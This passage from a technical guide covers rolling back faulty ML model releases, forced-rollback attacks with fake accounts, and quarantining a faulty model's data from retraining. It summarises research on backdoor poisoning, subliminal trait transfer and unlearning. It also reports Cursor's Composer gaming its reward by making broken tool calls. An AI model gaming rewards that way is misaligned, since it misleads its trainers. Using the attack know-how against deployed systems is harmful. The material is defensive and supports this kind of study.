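After the switch, the pipeline has to check whether the metric that triggered the rollback has returned to normal. Suppose the share of the support model's customers who asked for a human agent had risen from 15 to 20 percent. With about 500 customers after the rollback, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect a rate still at 20 percent nine times in ten. However, nobody is using the candidate any more, so the check can't compare it with the restored model over the same period.

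If the metric doesn't recover, either the candidate did not cause the problem or the rollback did not fully undo the change. The pipeline should then alert an engineer. Applying the same rule again might replace the incumbent with an even older version, which would probably do no better.

*Governed Capability Evolution* proposes a record of each rollback that lists the two versions, the type of trigger, the time taken, the state of the system afterwards, and whether recovery succeeded. The team should add the cause once it is known, and should accept "unknown" and "monitoring error" as answers, because engineers under pressure to close the record may otherwise blame the candidate. AWS recommends comparing the code and library versions of the two releases, and considering a rollback in other environments that might have the same fault, even if customers there have noticed nothing. A confirmed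 fault in one region makes the same fault more likely elsewhere, so rolling back the other regions requires less evidence from them.

### How often a rollback succeeds

*Governed Capability Evolution* measured how often rollback worked on a simulated robot arm. Separate software modules controlled how the arm grasped, aligned and placed objects. After an upgraded module had gone live, the researchers added sensor noise, changed the distribution of objects, delayed the arm's movements, or did all three. They ran 48 rollback attempts with each of five random seeds, 240 in total.

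Rollback succeeded in 79.6 percent of attempts, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points across the seeds. The success rates for the four kinds of disturbance ranged only from 78.3 to 81.7 percent, and each rate varied by 11 to 16 points between seeds, so the experiment cannot show which kind is hardest to recover from.

A rollback attempt counted as successful only if it restored a safe, operational state. This is stricter than the standard in many deployment tools, which often report success once the old version is running again. But it does not require full recovery, and task success recovered only partially after rollback. The paper lists several ways a rollback can fail, including corrupted state, mismatched dependencies and a trigger that comes too late, but does not report how often each occurred. Some failures may have come from the disturbances themselves, since the old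 module would also perform poorly with a noisy sensor.

Before an upgrade goes live, the full system checks whether it can still undo that upgrade. In one example from the paper, a new grasping module uses 40 percent more force and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays within the force limit, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check. Without the recoverability test, the success rate would fall to an estimated 58.3 percent. The researchers calculated this figure from records of the full system, without rerunning the experiment.

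These percentages do not transfer directly to a chatbot or a real robot. A chatbot has no arm to move to safety, so its rollbacks may well succeed more often. A real arm could do worse than the simulated one, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something. The experiment shows that a team should measure its own rollback success rate, because that rate changes the rollback threshold.

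Let *r* be the probability that a rollback works and *X* the extra cost when it fails, for example from an outage. Suppose also that a failed rollback leaves a harmful candidate's damage in place, and that the team pays *F* for any rollback of a sound candidate. Rollback is then the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{F+(1-r)X}{F+rM}.$$

With the earlier invented costs of $2,000 for a false rollback and $38,000 for a missed one, the threshold was 5 percent. If rollback works 80 percent of the time and a failure costs nothing extra, the threshold rises only to about 6 percent. If each failure causes a $10,000 outage, it rises to about 12 percent. Unreliable rollback therefore matters mainly when a failed attempt leaves the service worse off. Large canaries also become riskier when rollback is unreliable, because the team can't be sure of ending the exposure quickly.

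### When the monitoring fails

A rollback rule cannot fire if its measurements stop arriving. One safeguard is to let the candidate serve for only a short period, say ten minutes, and have the monitoring system renew that period each time the checks pass. If the period ends without a renewal, the traffic router returns users to the incumbent. This works even if the pipeline has crashed, provided the router enforces the limit itself.

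Release tools handle missing measurements differently. According to AWS's *AlarmConfiguration*, CodeDeploy stops a deployment by default if it cannot read the alarms, although a setting lets the deployment continue. Stopping does not itself roll back the deployment, so servers that already have the new version may keep it. Argo Rollouts pauses when results are inconclusive, but returns traffic to the old version if its checks after a full switch end in an error. If the checks before the switch have not finished in time, an optional timer marks them as successful and promotes the candidate.

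How a rule handles missing data can also decide whether a candidate passes. Argo Rollouts' *Datadog Metrics* explains that an empty query result from the monitoring service Datadog causes an error, and suggests substituting zero. In its example, the measured value has to be below 0.05, so a candidate with no data passes. If the rule instead required a success rate above 0.95, the same substitution would make that candidate fail.

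If many pipelines share one monitoring system, withdrawing every candidate that lacks data can cost far more than leaving them all in place. Suppose a company has 200 candidates in canaries, each with 5 percent of its service's traffic, when monitoring fails for half an hour. As in the earlier examples, 5 percent of the candidates are harmful, and a harmful one costs $1,000 an hour at full traffic. Leaving all 200 in place would do about $250 of damage. Withdrawing them would cost $380,000 in false rollbacks, and 200 simultaneous rollbacks might also cause an outage.

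The same figures help set the timeout. For a candidate serving everyone, the expected damage is $50 an hour and the expected cost of withdrawing it without evidence is $1,900, so monitoring would have to be down for 38 hours before the two were equal. If the team also estimates a 1 percent chance of a fault that costs $100,000 an hour, the limit falls below two hours. A ten-minute timeout may be far too short for an ordinary release, though it may be too long for a model that can transfer money.

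The pipeline can make better decisions by checking which model's data are missing. If only the candidate's are missing, the candidate may have broken its own reporting, and rollback is reasonable. If both models' data are missing, the fault is probably in the monitoring. The pipeline should then freeze all releases at their current share of traffic, alert an engineer, and start withdrawals only after a longer time limit, a few at a time. Rollbacks based on measured harm should continue as usual, because one faulty library can damage many releases at once.

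A brief interruption should not trigger a rollback. In a demonstration by the training company KodeKloud, the release tool aborted a release only after five consecutive errors in a health check, one more than the limit of four. Because a monitoring system that reports no problems may have stopped working, teams can also test it by regularly sending it an artificial failure and checking that it raises an alarm.

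### Forced rollbacks

Automatic rollback gives outsiders a way to influence which version runs. Suppose an attacker can get the support model's old version to reveal other customers' orders, and the candidate fixes this. The attacker can bring the old version back by making the candidate look bad.

An attacker may not need many accounts to trigger a rollback. The support model's early rule rolls back the candidate if its customers ask for a human 5 percentage points more often than the incumbent's, among the first 1,000 customers per version. If the attacker can tell the versions apart, perhaps by their writing style, fake customers can always ask for a human when they get the candidate and never when they get the incumbent. With 50 fake customers in each group, the average gap is 5 points, so about 100 accounts would trigger the rule roughly half the time. If the attacker couldn't tell the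 versions apart, the fake customers' requests would mostly cancel out. If missing data also triggers a rollback, an attacker who can block the candidate's monitoring data may not need fake customers.

In *A Look in the Mirror* (2008), Cappos and colleagues studied similar attacks on software updates. They examined ten package managers, programs that install and update software, and found all of them vulnerable to a malicious or compromised download server. Such a server could offer an old package with known flaws. The package would still carry its developers' valid signature, which shows who made a version but not whether it is still safe to use.

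The POODLE attack of 2014 is even closer to a forced rollback. To keep working with old servers, many browsers retried with SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996, when they failed to make a secure connection with a modern one. An attacker who controlled the network could make the first attempts fail, then exploit a weakness in SSL 3.0 to steal login cookies. Browser makers eventually removed SSL 3.0.

#### A minimum safe version

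The main defence is to keep a list of versions that are too vulnerable to restore and have the pipeline check it before every rollback. Android's verified-boot design, for example, stores a minimum version number in protected memory, and the phone will not start system software below that version. The number rises only after the new software has started successfully, so the phone can still return to the previous version if an update fails.

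A security fix makes it harder to decide when to ban the old version. If the team bans it as soon as the fix enters its canary, there is nothing to return to if the fix is faulty. If the team waits until promotion, an attacker can force a rollback to the flawed version during the canary. The team should probably ban the old version at the start of the canary if attackers already know the flaw and there is another safe way to run the service. A list of banned versions is more flexible than a minimum version number, because an older version may lack the flaw. The team should require a second person to approve changes to the list, since anyone who can remove an entry can make a banned version available again.

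#### Reduced service

When neither the candidate nor the incumbent is safe, the support service could disable access to order records, answer common questions from fixed text, and send everything else to staff. Customers would wait longer, but nobody could extract private orders. The team has to build this mode beforehand and test that it works and that staff can handle the extra requests. An attacker may be satisfied with slowing the service down, so a few fake complaints shouldn't be enough to trigger this mode.

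#### Corroboration

The pipeline can require a second signal that the same people cannot influence. Requests for a human and thumbs-down clicks don't corroborate each other well, because the same fake accounts can produce both. A fixed set of test questions that the team runs privately on both versions is a better second signal. Counting each verified customer once and hiding which version is answering also make manipulation harder.

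Requiring two signals makes the rule slower to catch real faults. If each signal independently detects 90 percent of harmful candidates and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, requiring both lowers detection to 81 percent and false alarms to 0.25 percent. This tradeoff makes sense for security fixes and for metrics that outsiders can easily influence. For server crashes or a confirmed leak of private data, one reliable signal should be enough to withdraw the candidate. The list of banned versions then determines whether the incumbent or reduced service replaces it.

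## Keeping a faulty model's data out of later training

Even after a rollback restores the incumbent and the metrics recover, the candidate's conversations and customers' reactions to them remain in the logs. If the team retrains on those logs, the next version learns partly from the model the team just withdrew.

### How a bad model affects its successors

Faults pass to later models most directly through reused text, because companies often train new models on earlier models' answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. ChatGPT used to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, and its reward signal tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew in answers written without the Nerdy instructions,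 at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from reused text, and reinforcement learning can also spread a habit beyond the situation that rewarded it.

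A model also influences which outcomes the team observes. When a bank's model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was honest. Suppose new customers make 1,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent, and a faulty model blocks 600 honest payments and 5 fraudulent ones. Of the 395 payments that go through, 15 are fraudulent, which is 3.8 percent, nearly twice the true rate of 2 percent. A successor trained on those records will overestimate the risk of new customers and may block even more of them.

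Jackson and colleagues ran into a related problem while training Cursor's coding model, Composer. They originally discarded every example that contained a broken tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor saw through monitoring that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

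A faulty model can affect data collected after its rollback by changing how users behave. Customers who have had several useless answers from a support model may start asking for a human as soon as the chat opens, and some will keep doing so for weeks. The incumbent's records then contain more of these requests, even though the incumbent hasn't changed.

Bad results can also lower the standard for later versions. If the support model's resolution rate falls by 10 points for three days at full traffic, its 30-day average falls by 1 point. A candidate 2 points worse than normal is then only 1 point below that average, within the 1.5-point margin.

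A concurrent control avoids this error only if the two versions learn separately. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) analyses tests in which later models train on data from both groups. Each version then differs from what it would have been if trained only on its own group's data, so the measured gap between them no longer shows what would happen if one version served everybody. In a canary, the incumbent could learn some of the candidate's fault from the shared data, which would make the candidate look less harmful than it is.

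### Three days in a 30-day window

Suppose the team retrains the support model every night on the last 30 days of conversations, and a faulty candidate serves for three of those days. If traffic is the same every day and the candidate handles 20 percent of it, its conversations make up 0.20 × 3/30, or 2 percent, of the training data. If it handles all the traffic on those three days, they make up 10 percent.

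| Time in service (invented example) | Share of the window at 20% of traffic | Share at 100% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 days | 2% | 10% |
| 10 days | 6.7% | 33% |

Rolling back after three hours instead of three days leaves one twenty-fourth as many faulty records. Keeping the canary small cuts the number by another factor of five. Having fewer faulty records is part of the benefit of an early rollback.

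Faulty records already in the training window stay there after a rollback, because each record is kept for 30 nightly trainings. If the team rolls back at the end of the third day and does nothing else, the next 30 trainings all include faulty records, and 28 of them include records from all three days.

The fault can also outlast the window. Suppose the team trains on the service's own answers, and each new model shows the fault exactly as often as its training data do. After three days at full traffic, the next model would show the fault in 10 percent of its answers. Those answers would enter the window too, so the rate would climb to about 24 percent over four weeks, then settle near 19 percent and stay there indefinitely, even after the original records had expired. If each model showed the fault only half as often as its data did, the fault would fade over several months. Removing the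 three days of records before the next training would prevent both outcomes.

### How many bad records do damage

Even a 2 percent share of bad data may matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of bad documents can matter more than their share. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

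With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

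A support service with 10,000 conversations a day would collect 250 records from a 20 percent canary in about three hours. But these experiments only loosely resemble accidental contamination. The researchers wrote every poisoned document to teach one association, and the clean text gave no competing example of what should follow the trigger. A faulty support model answers the same kinds of questions as the incumbent, so the incumbent's good answers counteract the bad ones in training. A fault confined to a rare situation, such as chats in one language, resembles the experiments more closely because few clean records exist to counteract it.

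The effect may also fade. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the response in a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such associations survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### Why inspecting the records may not be enough

Research on *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, suggests that a fault can reach a later model even if a team removes the records that show it and trains only on the rest.

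Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 how one model can pass a trait to another through data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out badly formatted answers and any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

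Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary language by having a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. Training on 10,000 of the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher with no such preference. The increase was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

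The same thing can happen with agents. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on logs from an agent with a tendency to take destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the obvious cases. A language model then checked the logs and found one more bad one among 1,200. Removing it did not reduce the transfer, which averaged 35.5 percent before and 41.8 percent after. The increase is probably chance, since individual training runs varied widely.

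Looking for one known fault may also be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they pick up the trait itself. *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that blocking one statistical pattern in the data can leave others that carry the trait. Altering the parts of the teacher that wrote the trait into its output cut the transfer by about half, but the paper tested this on only one model, with one pair of traits and one type of data. A team can't apply that remedy to conversations that have already taken place.

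#### Ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the first student, on number sequences the fine-tuned model generated. That student generated the numbers for training the next student, another fresh copy, and so on. The fine-tuned model mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent.

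When the researchers removed the standing instructions from the students' training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. Measurements of the models' internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every prompt. A descendant of a faulty model can therefore pass a behavioural test and still show the fault under other instructions. The measurement needed the original teachers, so a team could not use it to search for an unknown fault. The three chains are also not typical, because the researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced a high share of usable numbers.

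#### How far this applies to accidents

Subliminal learning may depend heavily on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The effect varied greatly with rank, the size of that additional set. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 21 percent at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the test instructions differed from those in training. Vo and colleagues point out that other researchers, who also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, regard this as part of how subliminal learning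 works and not as a flaw in the experiments.

These experiments closely resemble accidental contamination in one respect: a company's next model often has the same base as the faulty one and trains on its output, without anyone planting anything. But the students trained only on the teacher's data, while the faulty model's data makes up 2 or 10 percent of the support model's window. Vo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such traits survive when data from several sources are mixed. For ordinary faults, visible errors in the records are probably a bigger danger than hidden signals. Still, a team that has filtered out the visible errors can't assume that the remaining records are clean.

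### Removing the effect from a trained model

Deleting records has no effect on a model that has already trained on them. *Machine unlearning* is meant to remove their influence without retraining from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10 percent of the computing power used in the original training. None of the eight removed every type of poison.

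In one test, 750 poisoned pictures among 50,000 lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for a model retrained without the poison. The best repair method was to continue training on the clean pictures, which raised accuracy to 87.7 percent and recovered about four-fifths of the loss. Two methods that changed only the last layers of the network lowered accuracy further. Continued clean training was much less effective against poisons that made the model misclassify particular pictures, even though overall accuracy looked good.

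Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned data are hard to remove, and support them with simpler models. Poisoned samples move a model's weights further than ordinary samples do, so reversing the change takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect. Both reasons may apply less to data that is faulty by accident, since the attackers designed these poisons to do as much damage as possible with few samples. The classifier and the 355-million-parameter language model in the tests were also far smaller than today's commercial models.

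*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) studies errors that are closer to accidental ones. It gives randomly chosen training examples the wrong labels, much as careless labelling would, and then tries to correct the trained model. The corrections reduced the damage, but no method removed it completely, and none could adequately reverse the effect of 10,000 wrong labels. A faulty model's errors are usually more systematic than random ones, which could make them easier to find but also more harmful in the cases they affect.

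Retraining from scratch works only if the team knows which records to leave out. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that retraining reintroduces the fault when some poisoned samples remain unidentified. In some experiments, knowing 80 percent of the manipulated samples was not enough, even though they made up only 1 percent of the data. Schoepf and Foster's method can work from a partial list, and it reduced the average accuracy lost in the process from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

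Accidental contamination is much easier to trace than deliberate poisoning, because a company that kept its logs knows exactly when its faulty model was serving and to whom, whereas an attacker hides the poisoned records. Accuracy on new data still can't prove that unlearning was complete. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that an unlearned model can remain distinguishable from a retrained one even when the data contained no poison.

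### Tracking and quarantine

Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the source of data may still work when inspecting its content fails. For the support model, this takes five steps.

#### Label each record

Every record needs a label identifying the model version that shaped it, which may not be the version that wrote it. For example, if the candidate hands a customer to a human agent, the agent writes the reply, but the candidate's decision led to it. The label should therefore list every version that took part in the conversation, the customer's test group, the time, and whether each piece of text came from a model, a customer or staff. It should also mark customers who used a different version in the previous few weeks, because habits they formed with that version may affect the incumbent's records.

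The label has to follow the record into summaries, reward data and test sets. A team that labels only its raw logs will lose track of a conversation as soon as someone copies it into a collection of "good examples".

#### Delay admission to training

Waiting before training on new data gives the team time to notice a fault. In the earlier cost examples, staff detect the fault after 38 hours, so a two-day wait would keep the faulty model's data out of training. However, data about new products and customer problems would also reach the model two days late.

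How long to wait depends on how long faults usually go unnoticed. The sycophancy in GPT-4o was clear within about three days of the start of the rollout. The bug that deleted Claude Code's old reasoning lasted 15 days, and the goblins took months to trace. Waiting a few days would catch many obvious faults, but waiting long enough to catch the goblins would make the data useless for frequent retraining.

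During a canary, the team can avoid most of this delay by admitting the incumbent's records immediately and holding back the candidate's until promotion. If the candidate handles 20 percent of traffic, this postpones only a fifth of the new records. If the team assigns customers to the two versions at random, the incumbent's customers are still representative of all customers. After promotion, every customer gets the new model, so the general waiting period matters more.

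#### Quarantine on rollback

A rollback should trigger the quarantine automatically, because nightly training may start before an engineer has reviewed the case. The pipeline marks every record the candidate has influenced since it first served, including those from before the metric crossed the rollback threshold, and keeps them out of training, test sets and baselines.

The team should keep quarantined records because it needs them to investigate the fault and may want to use them for training if the candidate turns out to be sound. Customers still have the right to have their data deleted.

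#### Trace affected descendants

A version is affected if it trained on a quarantined record, started from an affected version's weights, or learned from an affected version's output. The team has to repeat the search for each affected version it finds, because that version may also have produced records.

The incumbent may also have trained on faulty records. If it retrains every night on records from both groups, then after two days of a 20 percent canary, faulty records make up 1.3 percent of its training window. The pipeline should therefore keep a version trained before the canary began and roll back to that one. A small share of faulty records doesn't always justify withdrawing a descendant that performs well, but while a clean replacement trains, the team should test the descendant for the original fault and related ones under several sets of standing instructions.

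#### Retrain from a clean checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and the clean checkpoint is the most recent one that no quarantined record influenced. If the team trains the support model each night from the same base model, it only has to leave the quarantined records out of the next training run. This needs almost no extra resources and is more reliable than unlearning.

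Composer is harder to protect because each version builds on the previous one. Jackson and colleagues (March 2026) report that Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' work with the current checkpoint, uses them to adjust that checkpoint's weights, and releases the result if it passes evaluations. A faulty checkpoint can therefore shape all or nearly all of the data for the next update, instead of 2 percent, and the effect does not expire after 30 days. At the maximum pace of one version every five hours, a fault that went unnoticed for three days could affect about 14 later versions. Returning to the last clean checkpoint would also discard whatever those versions had learned correctly.

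A two-day wait wouldn't suit this system, because Jackson and colleagues want nearly all the data to come from the version they are training. Older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They don't say in their published account how they would remove a faulty version's influence. Such a pipeline probably has to rely on running broad tests before each update and saving every checkpoint, so that there is a clean one to restore.

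Sometimes retraining is too expensive to do immediately. When GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit rather than restart the model's training. This is reasonable for a harmless habit, but an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and users could remove this one with a short command. For a dangerous fault, the team should keep the affected model out of service until it has a clean replacement.

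### The price of quarantining good data

In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, half of all rollbacks were false at the higher threshold, so half the quarantined records would come from sound candidates. The loss of data is usually small. Removing 2 percent of a 30-day window makes statistical estimates from it about 1 percent less precise, and removing 10 percent makes them about 5 percent less precise.

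Losing the newest records can matter more. If the candidate was serving all users, the quarantine removes three full days of records. A shop that launched a product on the first of those days would have no usable conversations about it, and the next model would answer questions about the product badly.

Quarantine also introduces bias when rollbacks coincide with unusual events. Suppose 5 percent of chats are normally about late parcels, but the share rises to 40 percent during a three-day courier strike. The average over the 30-day window is then 8.5 percent. If the strike triggers a false rollback of a fully released candidate, the quarantine removes all three days and the share falls back to 5 percent. The next model is then trained without any chats from the strike, and may do badly enough during another strike to cause another rollback.

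A canary at 20 percent of traffic causes much less bias, since the incumbent's records from the strike remain and the share falls only to 7.9 percent. The team can correct the rest by counting each of the incumbent's records from those days 1.25 times. This correction is impossible after a full release because the incumbent has no records from those days.

The quarantine should cover all of a version's records or none. Removing only the candidate's failures repeats Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls, because the remaining records make the candidate look perfect. Suppose a sound candidate served everybody for three days and resolved 80 percent of chats, the same as the incumbent. If the team removed only its unresolved chats, the resolution rate for the whole window would appear as 81.6 percent. The error of 1.6 points is larger than the margin in the support model's rule, and future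 candidates would face a standard that no version had met.

The team can recover part of the loss without knowing whether the candidate was sound. A customer's first message, written before the model replied, is usually safe to keep, and staff can write new answers to a sample of these messages. This costs money but preserves information about new products and strikes. If an investigation later clears the candidate, the team should release all its records together and correct any baseline it calculated without them.

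When the cause remains unknown, the team should decide whether to release or exclude the records by the same kind of comparison that decided the rollback, but with different losses. A weak suspicion is enough to exclude a fifth of three days' records, because so little is lost. Excluding all the records from three days of a product launch needs stronger evidence, and the team should include the loss of those records in *F* when it sets the rollback threshold for a fully released model.

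## Handling repeated rollbacks from one source

Rolling back a candidate and quarantining its data doesn't stop the source from submitting another candidate the same day. Repeated rollbacks may mean that the source has a real fault, or that the rollback rule triggers so easily that it withdraws sound candidates by chance. The team needs a response that stops a faulty source without blocking a sound one.

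### Why immediate resubmission is dangerous

Each resubmission gives a harmful candidate another chance to pass by luck. If every canary starts with fresh data, a 5 percent chance of promotion per attempt grows to about 40 percent over ten attempts and 64 percent over twenty. Few people would run twenty canaries for the same candidate, but a script can resubmit it indefinitely.

A broken data feed can cause repeated rollbacks. Suppose the shop's feed of order statuses freezes, so that every parcel appears to be in transit. The nightly retraining produces a candidate that misinforms customers, the canary detects the fault, and the pipeline rolls the candidate back. The same thing happens the next night. The pipeline never promotes a bad model, but each day another group of customers gets wrong answers, and nobody else can use the canary. If the shop retrained at Cursor's maximum pace, this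 could happen about 34 times a week.

If the candidate hasn't changed, the pipeline should combine the evidence from all its attempts. With Wald's test, it can save the likelihood ratio instead of resetting it to 1. A candidate rolled back at 9.9 to 1 for harm must still reach 90 to 1 for soundness, so the new data have to favour soundness by 891 to 1. In the earlier example, a sound candidate would need about 3,500 further requests on average, compared with 2,000 for a new one. The chance of ever promoting a harmful candidate stays at about 1 percent, however often the source resubmits it. The retest needs a maximum sample size in place of the old rollback boundary, because the candidate starts on that boundary.

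Most sources change something before they try again, so the old evidence only partly applies. The team can then make promotion harder with each attempt. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly promoting a candidate on the margin at the first attempt, 2.5 percent at the second, 1.25 percent at the third, and so on. The total chance across all attempts can't exceed 10 percent. For the support model, the promotion line would move from 0.3 points below the incumbent to 0.07 points below, then to 0.14 points above. A candidate equal to the incumbent would pass the first test 66 percent of the time and the third 43 percent, so this rule also delays sound candidates. If someone outside the source confirms that the fault is fixed, the count should start again.

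### Graduated responses

Most repeated failures don't justify excluding a source. The team can begin with mild restrictions and add stronger ones as the evidence grows. For the support model, the steps might be as follows.

| Record of the source (invented example) | Response | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| One rollback, cause unclear | One retest that includes the earlier evidence | Pass the retest |
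| One confirmed fault | Two-day cooldown | Submit a written cause and a fix |
| A second confirmed fault within a month | Canary at 1 percent of traffic instead of 5, with a stricter promotion line | Five releases in a row without a confirmed fault |
| Rollbacks well above the expected rate | Suspension and human review | Pass offline tests, get a reviewer's approval, and restart at 1 percent |

A cooldown stops rapid resubmission and gives engineers time to find the cause of the rollbacks, but it doesn't fix that cause. Where possible, the source should therefore regain access only after a fix. The team should publish the conditions for regaining access in advance, because a source with no way to regain it has a good reason to submit its work under another name.

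A smaller canary does little to limit exposure to a faulty candidate unless outcomes arrive late. If a test needs 1,000 requests to detect a fault, the candidate handles about 1,000 requests whether it receives 5 percent of the traffic or 1 percent, but detection takes five times as long at 1 percent. If the first results take three days to arrive, a 1 percent canary exposes one-fifth as many customers during the wait as a 5 percent canary.

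Suspending a source requires much stronger evidence than a rollback does. In the earlier invented example, a day without an improvement costs $1,500, so suspending a reliable source for 25 days when it has such an improvement ready would cost about $37,500, almost as much as a missed rollback. The argument that a false alarm costs little doesn't apply to blocking everything from a source.

### Why counting strikes is unfair

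A simple rule would suspend a source after three rollbacks. Suppose the rollback rule wrongly withdraws 10 percent of sound candidates, and a source submits 20 candidates, all sound. On average, two will be rolled back. The chance of three or more rollbacks is 32 percent, and the chance of six or more is about 1 percent. With 50 such sources, the three-rollback rule would suspend about 16.

A fixed limit of three rollbacks is unfair to sources that release often. A sound source with five releases has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching three rollbacks, but one with 100 releases is almost certain to reach three. The team should therefore compare a source's rollbacks with the number expected from a sound source with the same number of releases.

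A limit of six rollbacks in 20 candidates would catch a source with a 50 percent failure rate 98 percent of the time, but one with a 25 percent failure rate only 38 percent of the time. A moderately bad source may therefore go undetected for a long time.

Wald's likelihood ratio is a version of this comparison that the team can update after every release. Suppose a sound source has 10 percent of its releases rolled back and a bad one 30 percent. Each rollback multiplies the ratio by 3, and each release without one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the team suspends a source when the ratio reaches 20, at most one sound source in 20 will ever be suspended, however many releases it makes. Three rollbacks in the first three releases bring the ratio to 27, so the team suspends the source. Three rollbacks spread over 20 releases leave it at about 0.4, which is evidence that the source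 is sound, while six in 20 bring it to about 22.

The calculation treats rollbacks as independent, but they often aren't. If a single payment outage causes three rollbacks in one afternoon, the team should count them as one event. The team should also review causes before suspending a source. If investigators trace four of six rollbacks to a monitoring error, only two remain, and the source looks ordinary. Someone outside the source should record the cause, since the source has an interest in blaming the monitoring.

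Once the team counts only confirmed faults, it needs a new expected rate. A sound source may have 10 percent of its releases rolled back but very few confirmed faults, so six confirmed faults in 20 releases are far stronger evidence of a problem than six rollbacks of unknown cause. Teams that work on difficult changes will also have more confirmed faults than teams that make simple ones, such as spelling corrections in help pages. Comparing these teams would encourage everyone to avoid difficult work.

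### Penalties that decay

An old rollback is weaker evidence about a source than a recent one, because people repair feeds and teams change their methods. Internet engineers dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s. Routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A faulty connection can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, which engineers call *flapping*. Each change makes other routers recalculate their paths.

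In *BGP Route Flap Damping* (1998), Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan describe a penalty that rises by a fixed amount whenever a route disappears and then decays exponentially. A router stops using the route when the penalty passes an upper threshold and accepts it again when the penalty falls below a lower one. A maximum suspension time limits the total delay. They preferred this to a fixed waiting time for every route, because a wait long enough to stop flapping would also hold up routes that had never caused trouble.

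The same method works for sources of model updates. In this invented example, each rollback adds 1,000 points, the penalty halves every 14 days, suspension begins at 2,000 points, and the source may return once its penalty falls to 750. A source has rollbacks on days 0, 3 and 6.

| Day | Penalty before the rollback | Penalty after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 862 | 1,862 |
| 6 | 1,605 | 2,605 |

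The third rollback takes the penalty past 2,000 and suspends the source. The penalty needs

$$14\times\log_2\frac{2605}{750}\approx 25 \text{ days}$$

to fall to 750, so the source can return around day 31. It then still carries 750 points, and two more rollbacks within 11 days would suspend it again. A source with no recent rollbacks would normally need three.

The half-life determines which patterns the rule can detect. Villamizar and colleagues recommend a half-life considerably longer than the interval between flaps. With a 14-day half-life, a source that causes a rollback exactly every 14 days reaches 1,000, then 1,500, then 1,750 points, and approaches 2,000 without reaching it. A longer half-life would catch this source but would also lengthen every suspension.

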